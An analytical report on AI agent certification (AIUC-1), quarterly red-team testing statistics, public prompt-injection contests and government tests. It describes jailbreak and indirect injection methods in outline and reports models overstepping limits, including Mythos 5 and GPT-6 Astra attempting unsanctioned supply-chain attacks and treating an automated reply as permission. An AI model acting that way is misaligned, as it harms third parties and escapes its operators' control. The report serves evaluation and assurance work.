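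In the technical implementation, software between the model and the payment system checks that the agent is calling an approved tool and that the details make sense, for instance that the order exists and the refund is no larger than the price (D003.1). D003.2 covers limits on amounts and frequency. Because these checks sit outside the model, they still block a $500 refund if a shopper convinces the agent that a supervisor approved it. An instruction to the model never to refund more than $200 would be much weaker, because the model reads that instruction and the shopper's claim as part of the same text.

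AIUC's standard lists "rate limits and transaction caps", but its illustration describes the evidence for D003.2 as "rate or transaction limits". If a cap alone is enough, a shopper who wants a $600 refund can ask for $200 three times. Neither kind of limit prevents a wrong refund when a shopper claims that an undamaged $150 kettle arrived broken, because the order exists and the amount is below the cap.

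The operational evidence starts with the records of every tool call (D003.3). If the vendor has selected human approval for sensitive actions (D003.4), the auditor can check that a supervisor approved each refund above $200. The auditor can also look for the sign-off on the last change to the cap, if the vendor has put such changes on its E004 list. AIUC advised the FSB to rely on such records instead of the model's own account of its reasoning, because that account may not match the steps the model took.

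Finally, in the test for D004.1, an outside assessor tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, access restricted data and make decisions beyond its job. For the shop, the assessor might try the supervisor story, the three refunds of $200 and a request to see a neighbour's order. A document review can easily miss a flaw like the split refund, because the policy is clear, the cap works and the approvals are in order.

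AIUC's illustration ends with a report that records the pass criteria, the findings, the fixes and retests, the remaining risk, the conditions of approval and the level at which monitoring should raise an alarm. The institution using the agent then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The report is very close to what a buyer would want to read, but the announcements by UiPath, Intercom and Fieldguide include none of these details. AIUC told the FSB that it wasn't submitting a real case "at this time".

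### Who audits, tests and certifies

Under AIUC-1, AIUC does most of the work and audit firms do the rest. Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February. According to the press release announcing this (Schellman, 2026), AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificates, while Schellman collects audit evidence, handles reporting and provides "certification guidance". AIUC described the same arrangement to the FSB in July.

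AIUC, or people working for it, probably ran the test attacks on UiPath's agents, since that was the arrangement Schellman announced in early February. UiPath has given two accounts of the testing, and neither names AIUC as the tester. AIUC is a third party to UiPath in ISO's sense, because it neither controls UiPath nor uses its product. Still, naming the tester would have served UiPath's customers better.

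AIUC also accredits the auditors. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity firm, announced its provisional accreditation in May. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer and then did a "witness audit", in which AIUC watched it assess Cresta, which makes an AI platform for customer service. By November Sensiba had full accreditation.

Watching a firm do a real audit is a better test than reading its application. But in ISO's scheme, accreditation bodies are separate from the certifiers they examine, whereas AIUC examines firms whose work contributes to its own certificates. Schellman and BSI hold accreditation from outside bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 audits, which is some evidence of their general competence but doesn't cover AIUC-1.

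### The case against the arrangement

One of Zeltser's three objections is that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data flows to include. In July AIUC proposed a definition of "AI agent" for the FSB's glossary, but the AIUC-1 requirements still don't include one. A vendor could submit its lowest-risk agent and advertise the certificate alongside all its agents. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to distrust an answer as vague as "the agent".

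The vendor also picks its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser thinks promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened the credibility of SOC audits. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, advertised the partnership with Schellman as making certification "faster and more efficient". That may be true, and faster certification isn't necessarily careless. The Gujarat regulators were able to measure how far the choice and payment of auditors distort their findings.

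Zeltser considers the third objection the most serious. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zack Korman, whose argument Zeltser reports, sees a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC gains customers if vendors find its requirements achievable. It needs enough audit firms to grow, and it also decides which firms qualify. During the gap assessment, it helps fix the agent it will later test, so a bad result would reflect partly on its own advice.

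Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies.

The reply is somewhat persuasive, because a company that pays claims has good reason to find out which agents are bad. A rating agency, by contrast, collected its fee and didn't have to cover the bondholders' losses if the bond defaulted. An insurer that also runs the tests can check for the failures that led to last year's claims.

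But the discipline depends on AIUC bearing the losses. A vendor may want the certificate for its website and never buy a policy. If other insurers carry the risk, the losses fall on them and affect AIUC only indirectly. An insurer can also accept a mediocre agent and protect itself with exclusions, payout limits and a higher premium, none of which helps the vendor's customers. And many failures never become claims. If an agent wrongly denies a shopper a $40 refund, the shopper will usually give up. AIUC could address much of this by publishing how many certified agents it insures and how often they lead to claims.

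AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the FSB and argued that certificates should inform a financial institution's judgment, never replace it. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". AIUC's own role carries this risk. As long as it runs the technical tests for every certificate, any attack its testers haven't thought of will be missing from those tests for every certified agent.

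### The collaboration with the AICPA

In October 2026, AIUC announced a joint assurance certification with the AICPA, which developed SOC 2 and has much longer experience with auditors and their conflicts of interest. The two organizations bill it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The certification is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine.

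SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other fairly well. A SOC 2 Type 2 report would make up for the short track record behind a first AIUC-1 audit, and AIUC-1 adds attacks on the agent, which SOC 2 lacks. Accountants also answer to the AICPA and state licensing boards, so a body other than AIUC could discipline a careless auditor.

The partnership does less to address the other objections. Vendors also choose and pay their SOC 2 auditors, and the accusations against Delve concerned SOC 2 reports. Unless the pilot changes AIUC's role, AIUC will still write the AI requirements, run the tests and have an interest in the insurance. The AICPA also has an interest, since its members would sell the audits.

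How useful the October product, called an "assurance certification", is to buyers also depends on what document they would receive. AIUC told the FSB in July that certification "should not be treated as synonymous with assurance", because a certificate ordinarily records that set criteria were met, while assurance about a deployment means judging whether the controls suit that use and work there. A document like a SOC 2 report, with the tests and their results, could be much more useful to buyers than another certificate.

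## AIUC-1: outside testing every three months

AIUC-1 relies on testers who attack the agent before the vendor gets its certificate and again every quarter, because an auditor can't tell from policies, configuration and approval records how many attacks would succeed. Six of the 51 requirements in the July 2026 release cover this testing.

| Requirement | What the testers look for | Where AIUC sets the three-month interval |
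|---|---|---|
| B001: adversarial robustness | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and other deliberate manipulation | Only in the controls listed beneath it |
| C010: harmful outputs | Distressed, angry, offensive, biased or deceptive replies, and high-risk advice | In the requirement |
| C011: out-of-scope outputs | Replies on subjects outside the agent's job, such as politics or healthcare | In the requirement |
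| C012: customer-defined risk | Other high-risk replies on the vendor's list of risks | In the requirement |
| D002: hallucinations | Invented answers | In the requirement |
| D004: tool calls | Unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's job | In the requirement |

For the imaginary shop with the refund agent, D004 matters most, because its testers try to get money out of the agent. Under D002, a tester might ask about a warranty the shop doesn't offer and see whether the agent makes one up.

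The title of C012 is a little misleading because it mentions "customer-defined risk", while the text refers to the risk taxonomy, which the vendor writes under C001. A shop that worries about professional resellers abusing its returns policy should check that the vendor's taxonomy includes this kind of abuse, since otherwise the testers have no particular reason to try it.

AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board (FSB) that recurring tests also cover interactions between agents and recovery after something goes wrong. None of the six requirements in AIUC's own standard mentions either.

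### Who has to do the testing

AIUC titles B001 "Third-party testing of adversarial robustness", but the requirement is only to "implement adversarial testing program". Under its controls, testing should happen at least quarterly and include red-teaming, prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls. None of the controls refers to outside testers, so on a literal reading a vendor could pass B001 by using its own staff.

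That is probably not what happens, since AIUC runs the recurring tests itself and lists B001 among the controls that provide "external evaluation of the deployed system". But the wording is loosest for prompt injection, which is odd because that is the attack buyers of agents have most reason to worry about. AIUC could fix this by copying C010's instruction to "appoint expert third parties".

Under the other five requirements, the vendor should keep records of the assessors' qualifications and independence. Since AIUC does the testing, those records would be about AIUC, and AIUC also accredits the auditor who reads them.

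The vendor should also record what the testers covered, what they found, what it repaired and how long the repairs took. B001 adds that each finding should have an owner and a deadline based on its severity. *Third-party testing of tool calls* on myctrl.tools, a copy of D004 from before the July release, marks the requirement as mandatory. It describes the typical evidence as an outside evaluator's report with the risks tested, the method, the findings and the progress of repairs. *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, also on myctrl.tools, marks D002 as mandatory for agents that generate text or speech.

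None of the six requirements includes a pass mark. A vendor could apparently meet D004 with an agent that misuses its tools in 5% of tests, as long as outsiders ran the tests and the vendor is tracking the repairs. AIUC reviews the material before it issues a certificate and may well refuse in such a case, but a buyer can't tell from the requirements what failure rate AIUC would accept.

### After a bad result

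The vendor fixes the vulnerabilities that testers find before it receives its first certificate; *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, a page by the accredited audit firm Sensiba, describes them as "identified and remediated" in the testing stage.

What happens after a bad result in a later quarter is less clear. The only condition Fin's glossary gives for keeping a certificate valid is that the quarterly tests take place. AIUC requires a record of the finding and a timetable for fixing it, but neither its requirements nor its submission to the FSB states how badly an agent must do to lose its certificate, how long the vendor has to make repairs, or whether anyone tells customers in the meantime.

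Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A contract could require the vendor to share each quarter's results and to report any serious finding within, say, ten days.

AIUC has proposed to the FSB that a financial institution's assurance record list the date and scope of testing, any open findings, and whether the system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment. If AIUC published the same details for each certificate it issues, buyers could see which agents had trouble last quarter.

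### What a clean result shows

The reasoning that tied 3,000 clean conversations to a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 works for any number of tests. An agent with failure rate *p* passes all *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

For 2,000 clean tests, the limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. UiPath advertised "more than 2,000" scenarios, so 0.15% is roughly the lowest limit its tests could support if the products passed every one. UiPath hasn't claimed that they did. Sensiba describes "thousands of adversarial prompts" before a certificate is issued. With 5,000 clean tests, the limit would be 0.06%.

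A failure rate of 0.15% sounds low, and for honest shoppers it may be. But an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^1000 ≈ 78%.

This is a worst case, since 0.15% is the highest rate that the clean result leaves plausible, and the true rate may be much lower. For an agent with a tenth of that rate, the attacker's chance would be about 14%. But 2,000 tests can't reliably distinguish the two agents, because usually few or no attacks would succeed against either. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the testers would need about 58,000 tests in which no attack succeeds.

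How much this matters depends on the harm one successful attack could do. The refund tool has a $200 cap, so the shop might lose $200 to an attacker who spent a week trying. Most shops would accept that risk. A hospital whose agent can send out patient records shouldn't accept the same chance of a successful attack, even though its vendor could hold the same certificate after the same number of tests.

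The vendor can also limit the number of attempts. Under B002, AIUC asks vendors to detect and respond to attacks. If the vendor locks an account after 20 suspicious messages, an attacker with one account has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once at the 0.15% rate. With 50 accounts, the attacker can make 1,000 attempts, and the chance goes back up to 78%. The risk therefore also depends on how easily a stranger can open accounts, which the failure rate doesn't measure.

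### Where the calculation breaks down

The 0.15% figure applies to all the tests together, but a buyer usually cares about only some of them. UiPath's certificate covers three products. If the testers had divided 2,000 tests evenly among the three products and six testing requirements, each combination would have had about 111 tests, and a clean result for one combination would give an upper limit of 2.7%. UiPath hasn't published the actual split.

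The tests also have to be independent, and 2,000 scenarios may not be. If the testers wrote 40 kinds of attack and phrased each in 50 ways, and the agent treats every phrasing of an attack alike, they have run only 40 tests, and the limit is 3/40, or 7.5%. Most test sets probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Buyers can't judge where if the vendor publishes the number of scenarios without the number of attack types.

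The most important assumption is that the tests resemble what the agent will face, which is fairly reasonable for ordinary mistakes. Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit* claims that AIUC-1 testing is specific to the industry an agent serves, and that the tests of Fieldguide's agents therefore reflected the documents and workflows of audit firms. If so, the results should fairly indicate how often the agent invents a figure when a well-meaning accountant uses it.

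Deliberate attacks are the harder case. Suppose a forged delivery note in Portuguese fools the refund agent 30% of the time, but the testers never tried one. Their 2,000 tests find no failures, so the calculated limit on the failure rate is still 0.15%. A fraudster who has found the trick has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Other fraudsters can then copy it, and the rate that matters to the shop is 30%.

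Running more tests from the same list would not reveal weaknesses to other attacks, so the buyer needs to know which attacks the testers tried. Public red-teaming contests are useful partly because thousands of participants think of attacks that one team wouldn't.

Suppose the testers find five failures in 2,000 tests, the vendor fixes them, and a rerun of the same tests comes out clean. The rerun shows that the fixes work on those five prompts, but it doesn't support the 0.15% limit, because the vendor has adjusted the agent to the test. The original run supports a limit of about 0.53%. The repaired agent is probably somewhat better than that, but measuring how much better requires new attacks. A buyer should therefore ask for the results from both before and after repairs.

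### What repetition adds

Suppose one round of testing has a 0.3 probability of finding a flaw in the refund agent. If the vendor changes nothing and the rounds are independent, four rounds raise that probability to 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%, so the flaw still has about a 24% chance of surviving a full year of tests. Raising the chance of finding it above 95% would take nine rounds, or more than two years.

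If the testers run the same list of attacks every quarter, most of this gain disappears. If no attack on the list exposes the flaw, repeating the list won't expose it either, so the probability of finding it stays at about 30% after four rounds.

There is a small exception, because language models can respond differently to the same message. If an attack on the list works one time in ten, one run has a 10% chance of catching it and four runs have a 34% chance. But the testers could get the same benefit by sending each message four times in one afternoon.

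Rerunning an old list is useful for checking that a new version hasn't reopened a hole the vendor had closed, but it is a poor way to look for new flaws. Programmers do this kind of check routinely, and a vendor could do it for every release.

AIUC-1's rounds probably fall between the two extremes. Mindgard says the list of attack scenarios is updated quarterly. In its July documents, AIUC doesn't specify how much of the list changes from one round to the next, or whether new people do the attacking. The same organisation runs every round, so some blind spots are likely to carry over. A buyer could ask how many of the latest quarter's attacks were new, and whether any of the new ones worked.

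The 30% is only an illustration, and the real figure could be much higher or lower. To estimate it, AIUC could, with the vendor's agreement, have someone weaken ten safeguards in a copy of the agent without telling the testers, then count how many the testers find. If they found three, their clean results would deserve much less confidence than if they found nine.

Four separate teams could also run the four independent rounds in the same week. They would have the same 76% chance of finding the flaw, at roughly the same cost and about nine months sooner. That would be better if neither the agent nor the attacks ever changed. The case for spreading tests over the year depends on how quickly the agent and the attacks change.

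### What the interval misses

Fieldguide argues that testing should be frequent because vendors constantly update models and adjust prompts, so a pass from 12 months ago "says very little" about the agent a customer uses today. This is right, and it also applies, though less strongly, to a pass from three months ago.

If a vendor changes its agent at a random point in the quarter, the first outside test of that change comes about 45 days later on average, and about 91 days later at worst. Suppose AIUC tests the refund agent on 1 March, and on 8 March the vendor adds a tool that issues store credit. The next test is on 1 June, so for 85 days the shop runs an agent with a payment tool that no outsider has attacked, under a certificate that is still valid.

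A vendor that releases a new version every week produces 13 versions in a quarter, and the testers see one. Each version differs only slightly from the one before, so the tests provide some information about the other 12, and a flaw that persists from version to version will still be there when the testers return. But if the vendor releases a bad version and quietly corrects it a week later, the quarterly tests will almost certainly miss it, and so will anyone who reads only the test reports.

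A new flaw is first tested 45 days after it appears, on average. With a 30% chance of detection in each round, finding it takes a further 2.3 rounds on average, so the outside testers find it about eight and a half months after it appears. The vendor, its customers or an attacker may find it sooner.

These averages hold only if the vendor doesn't plan around the tests. A vendor that knows the date can hold back a risky feature until the day after, so the feature runs for a full quarter without an outside check. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers naturally avoid big changes just before an inspection. Unannounced tests would reduce the problem, but the testers would need standing access to the agent.

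It also matters which copy of the agent the testers attack. According to Schellman, AIUC evaluates "system performance in production", but the process starts with setting up a technical environment. These are consistent if the environment is an ordinary customer account. If it is a special copy, the vendor has to keep it identical to the production version, and a buyer should ask whether anyone checks that the two match.

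### Testing after a change

AIUC-1 schedules outside tests every three months. An alternative is to test whenever the agent changes in a way that matters, and AIUC-1 already includes some of this. Under C002, the vendor conducts internal tests before it deploys any change that needs formal approval, and under E004 the vendor decides which changes need that approval.

AIUC gave the FSB a much longer list of changes that should lead a financial institution to reassess an AI system. It defined a material change as one that could reasonably alter the risk, how well a control works, or an earlier conclusion about the system. For the refund agent, the two lists differ mostly on changes that involve money.

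| Change | Named in E004 | Named in AIUC's list for the FSB |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor switches to another language model | Yes | Yes |
| The vendor rewrites the agent's standing instructions | Yes, if the change is material | Yes |
| The vendor removes a guardrail | Yes | Yes |
| The vendor adds a store-credit tool | No | Yes |
| The vendor raises the refund cap from $200 to $2,000 | No | Yes |
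| The shop starts selling in Brazil | No | Yes |
| The system has a near miss | No | Yes |

E004 also covers changes to the user's workflow and anything else with a material effect, so a careful vendor would include the new tool and the higher cap, but a careless one could cite the wording to justify leaving them out. AIUC could close this gap by adding to E004 the terms "transaction authority" and "tools" from its advice to the FSB.

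Even then, the vendor would be testing its own change. Outside testing after every change on the longer list would be a much stronger check, but a vendor with weekly releases might need dozens of rounds a year instead of four. In its response to the FSB, AIUC proposes targeted reassessment. The institution works out which risks and controls a change affects and rechecks only those, if it can show that the change doesn't affect the rest. After an increase in the refund cap, for example, testers might spend a day attacking the payment tool and skip the tests for offensive language.

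It is easy to show that changing a cap leaves the rest of the system untouched, because a cap is a number in ordinary software. This is hard to show for a new language model or new standing instructions, because an instruction meant to make the agent friendlier may also make it more willing to believe a sad story about a broken kettle. A full round of testing is safer for those changes.

Another weakness of testing after changes is that somebody has to notice and report them. The vendor has an incentive to classify changes as minor, and a model developer may alter the underlying model without telling anyone. AIUC includes "the threat environment" in its longer list, but new attack methods appear without any change to the agent, and nobody notifies the vendor when they do. Tests on fixed dates don't depend on anyone's report, so they can catch changes that the vendor missed or preferred not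 to mention. The two approaches work best together, with a short outside test after major changes and a full round every quarter.

### Other schemes

HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, combines the two approaches in its draft AI security requirements. An organisation should carry out security assessments, such as red-teaming, before it deploys a new model, or infrastructure that is new or significantly modified, and at least once a year after that. It should then act on the results. The assessor checks this by reading a sample of the reports.

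HITRUST's draft is stricter than AIUC-1's quarterly testing in one respect, because it requires testing a new model before any customer uses it. But the draft doesn't require an outside tester, so its closest equivalent in AIUC-1 is the vendor's internal testing under C002. New instructions, new tools and higher spending limits don't trigger a test unless they come with a new model or significant infrastructure changes. With tests a year apart, a change that doesn't trigger one waits six months on average for the next. If each test has the same 30% chance of finding a flaw, finding it takes nearly three years on average.

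ISO/IEC 42001 audits happen even less often, and they examine how a company manages AI. startiso's *Maintaining Compliance*, from an online course on the standard, gives the life of a certificate as three years, with surveillance audits about 9 to 12 months and 21 to 24 months after certification. A company's management of AI changes more slowly than its software, so a yearly visit is more defensible. Payment-card companies settled on a three-month interval for outside scans of merchants long before AIUC did.

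Some developers would rather not have a fixed interval. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, leaves it to the developer to bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This makes sense for a company that releases a major model twice a year and wants its best testers to concentrate on each one. But it also lets the developer decide when no test is needed, and a buyer can notice a missed quarterly test much more easily than one the developer never scheduled.

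The same report describes a cheaper kind of outside check, in which the assessor examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions, sometimes by repeating a few of the tests. C002 already requires AIUC-1 vendors to keep records of their internal tests. An outsider could pick two or three of the 12 releases between quarterly rounds, ask for the test records, and rerun some of the tests on the saved versions. This wouldn't find attacks the vendor never thought of, but it would give the vendor a reason to test routine releases properly.

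## Public red-teaming contests and government tests of AI agents

A public red-teaming contest lets anybody attack an AI system and pays those who succeed, whereas a single organisation devises the attacks in AIUC-1's quarterly tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a contest for AI agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a share of $171,800 in prizes, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025).

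The agents ran on 22 language models from eight developers, and contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a job for the agent, simulated tools, a rule the agent must follow and a description of what counts as breaking that rule. In one scenario, a shopping agent is given its user's age, 14, and must not buy them a gun. An AI system judged each claimed success, and contestants could appeal its decisions to experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and its American counterpart.

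More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Contestants broke every model repeatedly and succeeded at least once in every scenario. They succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in material the agent read, compared with 5.7% when they argued with the agent in the chat. For the imaginary shop, this suggests that a forged delivery note is a bigger danger than a shopper with a persuasive story.

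Gray Swan then kept 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. With one attempt per scenario, the agents broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attempts most models failed in nearly all of them. These rates are high partly because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

The attacks also transferred between models. Those that worked on the most resistant models usually worked on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. One piece of text, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of scenarios on one of Google's models and in a third of them on models from Cohere and Meta. A fraudster could therefore develop an attack on a cheap public model and use it on a shop's agent he has never seen. Two vendors with separate certificates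 may also share a weakness if their agents run on related models.

### Whether attacks succeed less often now

The largest contest of 2026 with published results was also Gray Swan's. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They report that 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded, almost the same rate as in 2025.

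The organisers changed the rules between 2025 and 2026, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the results that nothing had changed. In 2026 the agent usually had to carry out the harmful action and also give its user a final reply that concealed it, which makes success harder. But contestants used only hidden instructions, the more successful method in 2025. They could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action to trigger, which few real attackers would know. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool. Nobody has measured how far these differences cancel out.

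The differences between models are more informative than the average. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Because both models were tested in the same contest under the same rules, a vendor could reasonably use these results to choose a model for a refund agent.

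The best recent models are probably harder to break than earlier ones, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, contestants had developed some of those attacks against the older model, and nobody had yet tried to develop any against the newer one.

Successful attacks also kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the contest ended, which suggests that contestants were not running out of ideas. A longer contest would presumably have produced more successful attacks on every model, including Opus 4.5.

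Gray Swan hopes to publish updates quarterly, the same interval as AIUC-1, with new scenarios and the latest models each time. New scenarios stop developers from tuning their models to old ones, but they also make it hard to compare one quarter with the next. Reusing a few secret scenarios in every round would help with comparison.

Developers have started to cite this kind of testing. Reflection released its first open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, in November 2026. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a chapter on outside "assurance evaluations" that includes Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests and a public bug bounty.

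The contests aren't fully independent of the developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the 2025 contest, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the 2026 paper. Hiding the models' names protects against contestants' biases, and government experts heard the appeals in 2025, but the developers helped design the 2026 scenarios.

### How long testers need to defeat safeguards

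AISI has instead measured how much working time its experts need to get past a model's safeguards. They look for a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI said it had found one for every system it had tested.

Some systems' safeguards now take longer to break. AISI attacked the safeguards against helping with biological weapons in two leading models released six months apart. Testers broke the earlier model's safeguards in ten minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The later model took them more than seven hours, and they had to develop a new attack.

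This is real progress, but only on one subject. AISI's Xander Davies compared subjects in a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*. According to its summary (Davies, 2025), testers needed five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to developers' effort, and found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that the newest model is the safest.

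In 2026 AISI evaluated the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Today, a South Korean news outlet, reported that testers found a way past the model's guardrails in about six hours, and that it worked on every malicious prompt they had prepared. That is less than the earlier figure of seven hours, but the two may not measure the same thing because the subjects differed, so the drop doesn't show that progress has stopped.

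Working time is easier to interpret than a success rate because it can be converted into a rough cost per attack. If an expert charges $200 an hour, seven hours cost $1,400, which nobody would pay to steal one $200 refund but somebody might pay for an attack that works on 500 shops using the same agent. However, AISI measured whether users could extract forbidden information, which is different from whether they could misuse a refund tool. Human hours may also soon be the wrong unit, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

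### The test of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 AISI published a test of how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved when, unlike in the contests, nobody was trying to trick it. AISI ran the test before OpenAI released the model. The test concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on.

The idea came from an accident in July 2026, when AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. AISI says it tested seven models over 122 runs and deliberately left internet access on, to match what a capable human attacker could do. During these runs, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the exercise, according to AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

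Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe how AISI then tested OpenAI's models for the same behaviour. They ran 100 scenarios five times each. In each scenario, the model had a difficult hacking exercise to solve, earlier attempts had failed, and somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by mistake. Other AI models simulated the network, the websites and the people, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real system.

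AISI switched off the classifiers, filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking activity before it starts, because it wanted to know what the model itself tends to do. With the filters on, it couldn't have told a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one that the filters had stopped. Similarly, a tester can't learn whether the refund agent would pay out $5,000 while the $200 cap is in place, which matters if somebody later raises the cap. But customers get the model with its filters, and the researchers think the filters would probably have blocked much of what they saw.

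Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs also ended before the model could finish, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

Clearer instructions made attacks much less common. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 (8%), which is still a high rate for an agent that had just been told the limits of its task.

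In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, which it treated as approval in 44% of runs. Many businesses plan to rely on an agent asking before it does something risky. These results suggest that a vendor should check what its software sends back when no human is there to answer.

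### What outsiders find that a vendor doesn't

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested it against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks. It concluded that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's figures, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to the security firm Socket's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

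AISI ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results can be correct because the tests used different scenarios, but a customer who read only OpenAI's numbers would have thought the problem was solved. OpenAI described outside findings of this kind in Astra's system card, but Socket complains that the company left them out of the launch announcement, which far more people read.

Outsiders may also combine skills that the vendor's testers keep separate. In July 2025 the American institute, now called CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that it at first thought attackers couldn't use. It then combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the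 agent's computer and posed as the user on other websites. Conventional security testers might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and testing the model alone wouldn't have found them.

Contests add variety to the attacks that testing finds. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across many models and scenarios with only small changes. The largest family covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Four of the 464 contestants contributed all the attacks in four of the five families. Nobody could have picked out those four in advance, so a vendor that hires five good testers has a fair chance of missing all four.

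Adaptation matters as much as numbers, since attackers who adapt have repeatedly beaten published defences that had reported no successful attacks at all.

### What outsiders miss

In the 2026 contest, no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios. But the roughly 12,000 attempts averaged only about 320 per scenario, so by the rule of three, the true failure rate in any one of those 24 could still be as high as about 1%.

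The rates are also weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use, because everyone in a contest is attacking the agent and most shoppers are not. A shop with 10,000 conversations a month and 20 dishonest shoppers would have incidents in far fewer than 3% of its conversations. An agent can also fail honest customers, for example by inventing a warranty, and neither contest would detect this because neither offered a prize for it.

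The contestants also attacked test setups rather than finished products. The organisers connected models to simulated tools, without the spending caps, approval steps and account locks that a careful vendor adds. The results help a vendor choose a model but are less useful to a buyer assessing the agent built on it. AIUC-1 at least has the advantage of testing the vendor's own system.

The testers' own set-up can be wrong, too. In December 2026 AISI reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists caveats, including that safeguards were switched off and there were no security staff to respond. A misconfigured router had also given the models an easier starting position than AISI intended. AISI disclosed the mistake, but a buyer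 who saw only the headline wouldn't know about it.

Failures that nobody has anticipated are the hardest to find. Contest organisers decide in advance which rules contestants may try to break, and AISI wrote its supply-chain test only after a model had attempted such an attack on real people. AISI says that fully assessing a model requires spotting failures that earlier models never showed, and that how to do this is an open technical question. Until it is answered, repeated testing will mostly look for the kinds of failure that have already happened.

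### Comparing one test with another

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) criticized the use of "red-teaming" for very different activities. Their purpose was often vague, and testers differed in what they attacked, what resources they had and what they reported. The tests above show that much of this criticism still holds.

| Test | What the testers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
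| 2025 contest | Successes per attempt | 3.4% |
| 2025 contest | Successes per user session | 12.7% |
| 2026 contest | Successes per attempt | 3.2% |
| 2026 contest | Successes per entry sent for judging | 12.8% |
| AISI, biological misuse | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | 10 minutes to over 7 hours |
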